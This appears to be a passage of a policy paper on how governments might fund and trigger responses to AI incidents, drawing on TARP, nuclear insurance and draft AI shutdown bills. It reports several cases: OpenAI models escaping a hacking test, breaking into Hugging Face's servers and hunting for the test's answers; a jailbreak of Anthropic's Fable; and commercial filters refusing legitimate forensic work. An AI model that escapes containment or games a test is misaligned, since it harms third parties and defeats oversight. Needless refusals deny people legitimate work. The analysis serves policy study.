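| Exchange Stabilization Fund | Treasury secretary, with the president's approval | About 20 days for Argentina; 3 days to announce the 2008 guarantee, which never had to pay | Used for purposes that Congress opposes |
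| Pandemic facility, insurance window | Formula | More than 4 months | Pays too late |
| WHO contingency fund | WHO officials' judgement | Often 24 hours or less | Too small |

A different cabinet secretary controls each of the two American funds, and the funds' records are very different. The secretary of Homeland Security must make a formal finding and defend it to Congress at once, while the Treasury secretary can act first and report later. This probably explains part of the difference, but size matters too. The Exchange Stabilization Fund can provide billions of dollars, enough to change the outcome of a currency crisis. The cyber fund's $80 million is less than 4 percent of what CISA spends on operations in a year. A secretary may reasonably think so little money is not worth a public declaration.

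TARP suggests that requiring a formal finding does not by itself stop officials from using a fund. The Treasury also had to make written determinations before buying bank shares or lending to carmakers, and it made them within weeks. But Paulson had hundreds of billions of dollars to spend and no other large source of money, and he didn't have to prove that he had no other source, as the secretary of Homeland Security in effect must. A test of insufficient resources protects taxpayers from paying twice for the same work, but the officials who apply it also manage the budget they would have to call inadequate.

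Officials may also hesitate because opening a fund for a false alarm is a visible mistake. If they keep it shut and the response suffers, critics will find it hard to show that the missing money made the difference. This hesitation grows the longer a fund goes unused, because nobody has practised making the payments and the first use sets a precedent. Standby contracts and small early payments can counter it by giving staff work to do before anyone has to declare a catastrophe.

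A formula avoids this reluctance, and it prevents an official from favouring a political ally. But its designers have to know beforehand what the emergency will look like. The World Bank set its triggers with WHO's help from historical data on known diseases, and the rules still excluded a deadly Ebola outbreak and delayed payment for COVID-19. Frontier AI has no comparable record of disasters to base triggers on. A simple rule could still be useful for part of a fund, for example by releasing a small fixed sum whenever a hospital loses its computers for more than a day, while larger and stranger cases are left to someone's judgement.

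## What an AI incident would require money for

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI system broke into Hugging Face's computers, and a government order took two Anthropic models offline. A shortage of public money does not seem to have slowed the response to either event. Hugging Face needed to know whose system it was facing, and Anthropic needed to know what had worried the government. But a worse incident could leave hospitals, utilities and households with costs they can't afford. Members of Congress have proposed emergency powers for such an incident, but their two most detailed bills include no money for the people who would be hurt.

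### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In mid-July its staff discovered that an AI system had spent a weekend moving through part of the company's network and had reached some internal data and credentials. By the time Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, staff had closed the security gap, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials, called in outside forensic specialists and told the police. They did not know whose system had attacked them.

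Five days later, OpenAI (2026) explained that its own models had broken into Hugging Face's servers during an internal test of their hacking skills, for which it had reduced some of their safeguards. The models got out of the test environment and searched the servers for the test's answers. OpenAI's security staff had noticed unusual activity, but Hugging Face was already containing the break-in when the two companies made contact.

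Neither company needed a special legal power, because each was acting on its own computers, and nothing in either company's account suggests that anyone waited for money. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker with leading commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), on the company's own servers, and finished in hours what would usually take days.

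Hugging Face's experience is weak evidence about other victims, because it employs AI engineers and had servers ready for the work. A county hospital would probably have had to pay for outside engineers and servers.

OpenAI also held much of the information that outsiders wanted. By 29 July it had brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and was working with METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, on an outside assessment of the models' behaviour. That day Forlini (2026) contrasted how much Hugging Face and OpenAI had disclosed, in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. More public money would not by itself have made OpenAI disclose more.

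### The order against Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They shared an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. It used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive goods and technology, on national security grounds (Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026)).

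The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, Americans included. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had shown the government a way around Fable's safeguards.

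Amazon researchers had found the method, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic tested it and concluded that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. The company had an interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, so others could check. It then trained a new filter that blocked the method in more than 99 percent of cases but also refused harmless requests more often.

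On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Users got Fable back on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

The government could hardly have acted faster on 12 June, even with a fund. More public money might have shortened the 19 days if government testers were short of staff or computers, but neither Anthropic nor the department has said that they were. One hint of a shortage is that Anthropic promised the government computing capacity for testing and staff to work beside its evaluators. Regulators are in an awkward position when they borrow equipment from a company to judge its products, and a public budget would help. But testing goes on all year, so the money for it belongs in an ordinary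 budget rather than an emergency fund.

The government was concerned about a weakness in a safeguard but used a law about foreigners. A power better suited to the problem would probably have helped more. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

### What a fund could buy

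These two events involved no deaths and no reported damage to hospitals or power supplies. The table lists what a fund might pay for in a wider range of incidents and what would have to come from elsewhere.

| Spending | What the money buys | What else the response needs |
|---|---|---|
| Outside responders and forensic work | Specialists for victims who have none | The developer's records |
| Computing capacity | Fast analysis of very large logs | A model that will examine an attack |
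| Emergency software repair | Staff and equipment to install fixes | A fix that works |
| Medical supplies | Drugs, vaccines, protective equipment | Factories and time |
| Relief for victims | Cash for people and institutions | Proof of who suffered a loss |
| Payments to users after an ordered shutdown | Temporary staff and substitute systems | A substitute that can do the job |

Specialists are hard to hire during an incident, when many others want them too. A government can sign standby contracts beforehand, as the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund already permits. It can also pay for investigators who are independent of the company they investigate. OpenAI engaged METR and Redwood to assess its models, and both promised to publish the terms, which should help readers judge the arrangement. If a public fund had hired them, the company would not have had to choose its own investigators.

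Computing capacity costs less than one might expect, at least for analysing an attack. Hugging Face did not report running short of servers. It advised other defenders to choose and check a model that they can run themselves before they need it. After the break-in, OpenAI also admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives defenders fuller use of its models. Somebody has to arrange such access in advance, because money alone cannot get a request through a commercial model's filter.

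Repairing software is more expensive because it has to happen in so many places. OpenAI's models got out of their test in July by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in another company's product. OpenAI reported the flaw to the vendor. After a vendor fixes such a flaw, every organisation that uses the product has to install the fix.

Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, called for a clearinghouse to identify and repair software flaws (ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026)). A clearinghouse can warn a small water company that its control software is unsafe, but a company with one part-time technician and equipment too old to update also needs money, probably within days.

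Medical supplies would matter most if someone used AI to make a biological weapon. Patients would need the same care whether or not the attacker had used AI, so existing health funds might cover it. A new fund would then be most useful in the early days, when doctors have seen a few unusual cases and nobody has established a cause.

An AI incident could most closely resemble a bank panic in its need for relief. After criminals attacked Change Healthcare in 2024, many hospitals and doctors could not bill insurers. They still had patients and would eventually get paid, but they needed cash for wages in the meantime. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, advanced them more than $3 billion, which solved the shortage, and later recovered nearly all of it. An AI system that disabled a payment network could cause the same problem in any industry, and few industries have a federal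 programme like Medicare that could lend to them.

### Paying for a shutdown

The last item in the table is the least familiar. When officials switch off a dangerous model, people who were using it safely lose access too. Anthropic described Fable as a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic's other models stayed available in June, which must have reduced the disruption for many of those users.

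Suppose that 1,000 clinics use a model to process prescriptions and that each would spend $2,000 a day on extra staff without it. A 19-day shutdown would cost them $38 million in total, nearly twice what Congress has provided for the cyber fund in a year. If the clinics could switch to an older model after two days, the cost would fall to $4 million. The length of the interruption therefore matters at least as much as the number of users, and paying for backups beforehand could save a good deal of compensation.

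There is a reasonable case for compensating those who lose money when a model is shut down. An official who knows that a shutdown will close clinics may wait too long for better evidence, and a clinic that expects to lose money may not report a model's odd behaviour. The US Department of Agriculture has a similar problem with avian flu. It pays farmers for birds that it orders them to destroy, but not for birds that have already died of the disease, so farmers lose less money if they report early.

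Full compensation would create moral hazard. A clinic that knew the government would cover every lost day would have little reason to keep a backup. To limit this, a fund could cover only part of the loss, cover only the first few days, or pay only users who had a tested backup plan. These rules would be unpopular with the clinics that most needed help.

### Power without money

The government can sometimes use a fund to pay for cooperation instead of using a legal power to compel it. In October 2008 the Treasury could not force nine banks to accept capital, so it offered terms that they would have been unwise to refuse. But it is hard to imagine Congress approving a payment to an AI company for switching off a model that was attacking hospitals. Legislators would want the government to have the power to order the shutdown.

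U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* on 23 July 2026. A draft dated 13 July would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing. The companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users or shut it down entirely.

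An emergency order under the draft would work as follows:

1. The secretary of Homeland Security consults the secretary of Commerce and the director of national intelligence, and determines that a "covered incident" has occurred.
2. The secretary orders the company to take proportionate action, up to a shutdown. The company must preserve the model and its records, and warn users as far as practicable.
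3. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order stays in force. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails.
4. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

A company that ignored an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. This procedure is much more definite than the one Anthropic faced in June, and the company would at least know which kind of incident the secretary had found.

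The draft bill is about powers and contains no appropriation or compensation, but it would need some money to work. In writing the rules, the secretary would have to consider the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether companies should be able to move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier model. A hospital would get no money to prepare its own systems for that move. The secretary must also verify that a company has obeyed, through audits, inspections or other forensic work. That job would fall to CISA, which runs the cyber fund and has already shrunk.

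Oversight would be fairly limited. The secretary must report each order to Congress, but the draft sets no deadline for the report, and it exempts the companies' confidential submissions from freedom of information laws. There are good reasons to keep details of a dangerous flaw secret, but secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether an order was justified.

The bill had not become law by late November. Lieu had just become chair of the House Democratic caucus and wanted Congress to pass the bill before the new Congress meets in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If Congress does not, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

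The White House has preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, a policy the vice president praised (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). On 29 September it issued an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), and presented an accord with the industry. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary, with the companies in effect policing themselves. Five days after the order, Trump named Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force he called the "Super Intelligence Force".

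The task force is to coordinate federal work on AI and consult groups from consumers to infrastructure operators, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff. It could be useful in an emergency, since somebody has to decide which department responds. But a voluntary accord works best with companies that would have cooperated anyway, and a president can't create a fund by executive order, because only Congress can appropriate money.

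Britain has no power to halt a model's deployment, as a House of Commons committee has complained. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 does give ministers a general power to make temporary regulations in an emergency, and these may let the government take property with or without compensation. But ministers did not use this power even during the pandemic, and it would be little help against a model running on servers in another country.

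### How bad an incident has to be

The American proposals set very different thresholds for serious harm:

| Proposal | Harm threshold | What counts without that harm |
|---|---|---|
| Lieu–Moran bill, July draft | At least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage | Interfering with a shutdown, hiding from monitoring, loss of control |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Theft of or tampering with a model's weights, loss of control, deceiving the developer |
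| Anthropic's reported draft | A risk of more than 50 people killed or injured, or $1 billion in damage | The threshold itself concerns risk, so no harm need have occurred |

In October, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* summarised a Politico report on Anthropic's draft. Its headline refers to 50 deaths, but the article counts people killed or injured, which is a considerably lower threshold. Under the draft, the government could block a model's release only if the model posed a risk on that scale, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine the company and its models, and the company could pay them as long as this did not compromise their independence.

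If Anthropic's account of the June bypass is right, the government could not have blocked Fable under this draft, because the method gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models. A company whose product was just recalled naturally wants a high bar for the next recall. But a high bar has some merit, because blocking a model can interrupt the work of millions of people who have done nothing wrong.

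The same bar would be much too high for releasing money. Nobody can show on the first morning of an incident that the damage will exceed $1 billion, or even $100 million. Hospitals may not know for weeks how much they have lost. A harm threshold is more useful later for deciding who gets compensation, once officials have had time to count the losses. To send investigators, a fund needs something more like the World Health Organization's $50,000 to look into an undiagnosed illness.

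Events that count without causing harm are also hard to define. The break-in at Hugging Face killed no one, and neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI has put a figure on the damage. It would qualify under the Lieu–Moran draft mainly as a loss of control, but the draft excludes anything that happens within "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were taking a test. One could argue that the test stopped being structured when the models left it, or that red-teaming, as the draft defines it, takes place in a controlled environment. Both arguments are sensible, but a company facing a shutdown would pay lawyers to dispute them. The draft predates Hugging Face's announcement by three days, so it can hardly have been written with this case in mind.

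Anthropic has proposed a different kind of scale for jailbreaks, the methods of getting around a model's safeguards, and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Officials can estimate these things before anyone is harmed, so the scores could help them decide when to investigate. But the companies would be writing the scale for their own products, and it would not cover a model that breaks out of a test on its own.

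Any threshold also depends on someone reporting the incident. The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report, and the Lieu–Moran draft would give them 15 days. California's 2025 frontier AI law also allows 15 days, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If OpenAI had first learned of the July break-in from Hugging Face's announcement, a 15-day limit would have let it wait until 31 July to tell the government, about two weeks after Hugging Face had contained the attack.

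Developers have these duties, but in July the victim alerted the public. A fund triggered by the developer's report would have started late, and might not have started at all if the developer had not recognised its own model.

### How an AI incident differs from a bank panic

Money was itself the remedy for the bank panic of 2008, but it often is not the remedy for an AI incident. If Congress had given Hugging Face $10 billion on 16 July, the company would still not have known whose models had attacked it, because that information was in OpenAI's records.

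A promise of money can also stop a run, as the guarantee for money market funds did, but it will not stop a malfunctioning model. In an AI incident, a promise might have the much smaller benefit of reassuring the people affected, such as a hospital's suppliers, who will keep delivering if they expect to be paid.

The Treasury could also act without a precise diagnosis, because it could offer every bank the same terms. Responders to an AI incident have fewer remedies that they can apply to everyone. They could order every large model to shut down until they found the one responsible, but that would be enormously expensive, and hospitals might lose the tools they were using to respond. Hugging Face was relying on an AI model to investigate. The government usually has to know which model is responsible before it can use its power sensibly, and in July the public waited five days to find out.

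Expertise would also be harder for a government to obtain than it was in 2008. Bank regulators had examined most of the nine banks for years before that October, and the Treasury could hire people from Wall Street who understood preferred shares. Only a few companies can build frontier models, and the people who best understand a misbehaving model probably work for the company that made it, which gives them a strong reason to play down the problem. A fund can pay for outside experts, but it cannot train them in a week. It would have to support them in years without incidents, when legislators are most tempted to cut the budget.

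An AI incident may also require spending abroad. The panic of 2008 was international too, but each government could put capital into its own banks, and several did within days of one another. TARP could buy only from institutions with significant operations in the United States. A similar rule in an AI fund would exclude a foreign hospital or software firm without such operations, even if repairing its systems were the cheapest way to protect American ones.

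Legal power has the same limit. In June an order about foreigners also cut Americans off from two models because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones. Open-weight models are even harder to control because people around the world may have copies on their own machines. The Lieu–Moran draft covers companies that offer a model as a service. An order to one of them would not switch off copies that people had already downloaded, and no fund could buy all those copies back.

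### When the first diagnosis is wrong

In an AI incident, as in a financial crisis, officials would have to act before they understood the problem. They might therefore start with the wrong remedy, as Paulson did in 2008 with his plan to buy mortgage assets.

The July break-in went through a similar change in five days. Hugging Face at first reported a crime by an attacker who might have been using an open-weight model or a commercial one with its safeguards removed. Then OpenAI came forward, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent" (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Hugging Face went from searching for a criminal to investigating jointly with OpenAI, whose test had gone wrong.

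If a fund had existed that month to pay only for attacks by criminals or foreign states, its managers might have approved a grant on 16 July and had to withdraw it on the 21st, although the victim's computers still needed the same repairs. If the fund had covered only accidents, they would have refused the grant on the 16th for lack of evidence. A fund that covered the harm regardless of its cause would have avoided both mistakes.

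The government also changed course on its June order. It first barred foreigners from two models, then accepted a better filter and promises of closer cooperation. Money approved on 12 June to help Anthropic check its users' passports would have been useless by the end of the month, unless officials could have spent it on testing the filter.

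## Who would pay into an AI incident fund, and whom it would protect

An AI incident fund could pay for the public response, compensate victims or rescue the company at fault. Rescuing companies encourages carelessness the most, and paying for the public response encourages it the least. The money could come from taxpayers, AI companies or investors. Taxes are the quickest source. A levy on the companies that might cause the harm seems fairer, but could take years to build up the fund. Congress planned for the financial industry to cover TARP's losses afterwards, but the industry never did.

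### Response, compensation and rescue

Suppose a developer worth $20 billion is considering a precaution that would lower the chance of a $50 billion disaster by one percentage point. The precaution would save society $500 million on average, but the company only $200 million, because the company can't lose more than it has. The table shows how different funds would change the company's side of this calculation.

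| What the fund does | Company's loss in a disaster | What the precaution is worth to the company |
|---|---|---|
| No fund exists | $20 billion | $200 million |
| Spends $1 billion on emergency response | $20 billion | $200 million |
| Compensates victims, then pursues the company for the money | $20 billion | $200 million |
| Rescues the company once it has lost $5 billion | $5 billion | $50 million |

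If the precaution costs $100 million, the company will buy it unless it expects a rescue. Public spending on engineers and medical supplies doesn't affect the decision, because the disaster would still ruin the company. Compensating victims leaves the decision unchanged only if the fund takes over their legal claims against the company. A fund that pays the victims and releases the company from liability has rescued the company, even if legislators call it a victims' fund.

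Emergency response carries some moral hazard in smaller incidents. If the damage is $1 billion, the company can afford to pay for all of it, so $100 million of free public help leaves it $100 million better off. The fund could avoid this by billing the company.

Now suppose the precaution costs $300 million. Society would still gain from it, but the company would not buy it even without a fund. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay all the damages it owes. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, argues that no AI company could cover a large enough catastrophe, citing Hurricane Katrina's estimated $125 billion of damage for comparison. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists a related problem, charity hazard, in which companies take too little care because they expect a government bailout. Both problems can exist without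 a fund, so refusing to create one does not give companies the right incentives.

Friedman suggests that a government might rescue a developer that had just caused a disaster because the company might be close to a safety breakthrough, or because its staff and technology might pass to a less scrupulous owner or a foreign competitor. These are serious concerns, but a government could address them without saving the shareholders. It could pay the safety staff and secure the models while the company went through bankruptcy, much as the US government kept GM's factories running in 2009. Banks took more risk after the government approved them for aid, which is a reason to prefer this approach to a rescue.

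### Taxes and levies

General taxation is the simplest way to pay for emergency response. Congress appropriates the money, as it did for the cyber fund, and officials can spend it without first collecting anything from companies. Taxes can also pay for the response to incidents caused by developers a levy might not reach, such as a foreign company or the defunct maker of an open-weight model. People who never use AI would have to contribute, but they might also need a hospital that responders are trying to reopen. The main drawback is that a reckless developer pays no more than a careful one.

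*Preparing for an inevitable AI emergency*, a June 2024 opinion article in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, called for AI companies to finance an emergency fund. Congress would set their contributions based on revenue or the scale of their AI operations, and an independent body would collect the money and handle claims. The article used "emergency" very broadly, to include cyberattacks, bioweapons and mass unemployment. A fund that had to support millions of unemployed people would have little left for a cyberattack.

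Even a narrower fund would take a long time to fill. If the companies together earn $50 billion a year, a 1 percent levy raises $0.5 billion a year. The table shows how long collecting $10 billion would take, ignoring interest and assuming no incident drains the fund.

| Levy | Annual revenue of the industry | Years to reach $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Stays at $50 billion | 20 |
| 1% | Starts at $50 billion and grows 50% a year | 6 |
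| 5% | Stays at $50 billion | 4 |

Congress could instead lend the fund $10 billion on the first day and use the levy to repay the loan. But at 4 percent, interest in the first year would be $400 million, most of what a 1 percent levy brings in. If revenue did not grow, repayment would take about 41 years. A small levy can therefore pay for investigators and standby contracts, but it could not soon cover the damage from a catastrophe unless the industry grows very quickly.

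Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. A company with a popular and fairly harmless chatbot would pay more than a small laboratory that neglects security. For his own scheme, Friedman suggests a formula based on AI revenue, computing power and the number of parameters in a model, which he compares to the way the FDIC charges banks for deposit insurance. But all three inputs mostly measure size, so two equally large developers would pay about the same even if only one tested its models properly, and the fund would need inspectors to reward the more careful one.

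Other proposed taxes on AI companies would compete with an incident levy. The 2026 bill from Representatives Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee would tax the value of a company's tokens or its revenue from AI services, whichever raises more. According to Osmonbekov, the rates would be 2 percent on tokens and 3 percent on revenue when unemployment is 5 percent or less, and would rise with unemployment. On revenue of $50 billion, the tax would raise at least $1.5 billion a year, enough to fill a $10 billion fund in under seven years, but the sponsors want to spend the money on jobs in construction and care.

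The unemployment rate is a clear trigger because the government publishes it every month. But it can rise for reasons other than AI, so the tax would also go up in a recession that had nothing to do with AI. And a cyberattack that shut hospitals for a week without putting anyone out of work wouldn't trigger the tax increase at all.

### Charging the industry afterwards

A government can also spend first and collect from the industry later, and Congress put a version of this into section 134 of EESA. The White House budget office had to report TARP's net position after five years, in October 2013. If there was a shortfall, the president had to send Congress a bill that "recoups from the financial industry an amount equal to the shortfall" (U.S. Congress).

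In January 2010, before the deadline, President Obama proposed a fee on the largest financial firms. "We want our money back, and we're going to get it," he said, according to Courthouse News. Congress never enacted the fee, and TARP still had a shortfall when the five years were up. The U.S. government's *Financial Stabilization Efforts and Their Budgetary Effects*, a chapter of the president's 2015 budget, put TARP's cost at $39.0 billion and noted that this excluded the effects of any proposal under section 134. The Congressional Budget Office's *Report on the Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2013) had estimated $21 billion a few months earlier.

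Section 134 was weak because it required the president to ask for the money but did not require Congress to agree. It also named the financial industry as the payer, but by the time Obama proposed his fee, banks were repaying what they had received, and the administration expected to lose about $120 billion, mostly on AIG and the carmakers (The A&T Register's *Obama considers levy for rescued firms*). The government ended up making money on the banks but not on the carmakers, so the charge would have made banks cover its loss on GM.

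There was still a case for the fee. The banks had sold shares to the Treasury on generous terms, and they gained when the whole rescue helped calm the markets. But by 2013 they could point to their repayments, and members of Congress could see the loss was far smaller than they had feared.

An AI fund with a flexible mandate would face the same difficulty. If officials can change the remedy during an incident, they can also change who benefits, and the companies required by law to pay may object that the money went to others. The company at fault might also fail or be sold within five years, leaving its careful competitors to pay.

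### The nuclear model

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 avoids part of this problem by fixing the industry's contributions before any accident. Nuclear plant owners promise the money in advance but pay most of it only if an accident happens. The system works as follows:

1. The owner of each plant site buys $500 million of private liability insurance.
2. If the damage is greater, the owners of all the covered reactors share the excess, up to $158 million for each reactor.
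3. If a court finds that the claims may exceed these two layers, the owners can owe a surcharge of up to 5 percent, or about $7.9 million per reactor.
4. If the money still runs out, Congress considers whether to provide more.

The Congressional Research Service (2025) counts 95 covered reactors, so the first two layers come to:

$500 million + 95 × $158 million = about $15.5 billion

The surcharge would raise the total to nearly $16.3 billion. In an accident costing $10 billion, the plant's own insurance would pay the first $0.5 billion, and all the reactors' owners would cover the remainder at $100 million per reactor. This gives every owner a financial reason to care how safely the others operate.

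The act is less generous to victims than its admirers suggest. It capped the liability of plant owners to encourage private investment, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes the government as the third layer of the insurance, but the NRC's fact sheet mentions only a commitment that Congress will "determine whether additional disaster relief is required" (NRC). If damage exceeded the cap, victims would bear the excess unless Congress voted to help them during the emergency, just as the banks depended on a vote in 2008.

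The industry layer would also be harder to build for AI, because there are so few frontier developers. Raising $15 billion would require $158 million from each of 95 reactors, but $3 billion from each of five AI companies. An AI disaster on that scale would probably reduce the value of all five companies just when they had to pay.

Gregory Allen nevertheless recommends a layered backstop of this kind in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), written for the Washington think tank CSIS. He mainly worries that businesses won't be able to insure their use of AI. More than 60 insurance groups have filed to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, and specialist AI policies cover at most about $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of cover. Allen takes his rough figures for the layers from Trout, Koyejo and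 colleagues, who sketch a private layer of about $500 million and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. The federal government would pay only after both were exhausted.

Allen wants Congress to prepare the backstop but hold it back until a national database of AI incidents has produced some figures on losses, since a backstop without them would be "authorized in the dark". Better data would help insurers price common failures, such as a chatbot that approves false invoices. But thousands of reports of such failures would reveal little about the chance of a $50 billion cyberattack, and if one happened before the figures were ready, there would be no backstop.

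Allen is more persuasive about what should trigger the backstop. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers disputed whether the policies' exclusion for acts of war applied. About $1.4 billion was at stake, and they did not settle until January 2024. Allen therefore wants the law to specify the type of model failure, the total loss that triggers the backstop and the official who certifies it.

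The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think that fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated. They note that existing policies pay some AI claims, and expect a specialist market to grow as it did for cyberattacks. Allen answers that if they are right, the backstop will never pay out and will cost nothing. But a backstop can have a high expected cost even if it will probably never be used, as the Congressional Budget Office's $25 billion estimate for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac showed. If companies don't pay for the backstop, it could also make them less careful.

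For that reason, Trout and colleagues want the government to ask for something in return, such as security requirements, more openness or regular contributions from the industry. They contrast Price-Anderson with the federal terrorism insurance programme created after the September 2001 attacks. They call that programme a straight subsidy, and it may have led to moral hazard. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) also proposes three layers, with compulsory liability insurance at the bottom, an industry pool for recurring losses in the middle and federal reinsurance at the top.

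A layered backstop mostly protects policyholders. A hospital with a policy that covered the incident would get paid, but a household without one would need a valid claim against someone who was insured, and proving it could take years.

### When the company at fault cannot pay

Almost everyone in this debate agrees that the company at fault should pay first. They divide over who should pay next:

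| Proposal | Who pays once the company has run out of money |
|---|---|
| Layered federal backstop | Other AI companies, then taxpayers |
| Mutual insurer | The insurer that the companies own together, up to its limit |
| Shared residual liability | Other AI companies |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors, up to the value of the bonds |
| Strict liability alone | Other developers of the same model, if there are any; otherwise the victims bear the loss |

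The mutual insurer that Dattani and two colleagues proposed in Lawfare would enforce safety standards on its members and pool their safety research. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, takes as its model the fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick. All three work for or advise a company that develops standards for AI insurance, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

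Trout thinks such a mutual is unlikely to form unless Congress requires developers to insure against catastrophes. He would limit the requirement to risks that ordinary policies exclude. He would also bar a developer from meeting it through an insurer it owns alone, because the developer would then be insuring itself. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* also argues for compulsory insurance, on the ground that insurers who have to pay claims want to judge risks accurately.

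A mutual could know far more about its members than a government inspector does. But Franklin's mutual insured many houses, most of which would not burn in the same year. A mutual of five AI companies would spread risk much less, and one failure could exhaust it. The members are also fierce competitors and might be reluctant to show one another their mistakes.

Under Friedman's proposal, if a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the law would require the rest of the industry to cover the remainder, in proportion to how risky each company was. He borrows the idea from state guaranty funds, which pay policyholders when an insurer fails. To limit moral hazard, the other companies would normally pay only after the one at fault had spent everything it had. He also considers earlier triggers, such as a fixed sum, and suggests that the payments could be loans to the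 company at fault.

Friedman expects developers to police one another, since each would suffer from the others' recklessness. He would add an antitrust exemption if they needed one to agree on safety practices. But one company's failure could spread to the others. If the unpaid damages came to $40 billion and four equally risky companies remained, each would owe $10 billion. A cap on contributions, as in Price-Anderson, would protect the four companies but leave victims to bear the remaining losses. As Friedman acknowledges, the scheme also depends on courts finding the first company liable, so it would not help anyone in the first week of an incident.

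Catastrophe bonds, like those in the World Bank's pandemic facility, could pay faster and would bring in money from outside the industry. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes bonds on which AI developers would make the yearly payments, while a separate legal entity would hold the investors' money in safe assets. The article assumes an average loss of 2 percent a year. It predicts that investors would demand another four to six times that figure because nobody can estimate the risk well, bringing the total to 10 to 14 percent.

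If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the combined $50 million a year would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. After seven to ten years without a disaster, they would have paid investors as much as the bonds could ever pay out. The developers could save the same sum themselves over that time, but the bonds would make it available from the first day. Developers that scored as safer on an index based on independent audits would pay less.

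The cover would be small for a catastrophe, although it could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion, according to the article. Investors would also lose money at a bad time, since a disaster would probably push down AI shares too. The trigger is as hard to define as it was for pandemics. A court judgment is accurate but slow, while a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to resources above some limit, is quick but may not identify a real catastrophe. The article proposes setting the money aside when the event occurs and releasing it after a court confirms liability. That would protect investors from false alarms, but a hospital could still wait years for the money.

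### Bessent's refusal

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent refused to absolve the AI companies. He complained that they were warning of a possible catastrophe while asking for a "liability shield", which he called "good business for them, bad business for the American people". He held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face break-in and said the laboratories could slow down whenever they wanted (Pringle).

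His refusal makes sense as a policy on moral hazard. A developer that believes him has more reason to buy the $100 million precaution. But the refusal doesn't help a company pay for damages that exceed its assets. Friedman points out that under present law the victims absorb whatever the company can't pay. Taxpayers would probably share the cost through hospitals, unemployment benefits and disaster relief. Even without a backstop, then, the public bears much of a very large loss, but nobody has decided in advance how to divide it or asked the companies for anything in return.

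Price-Anderson's cap on liability is the kind of shield Bessent rejected. His position is compatible with a fund that compensated victims and then pursued the company for the full amount, because the company would owe as much as before.

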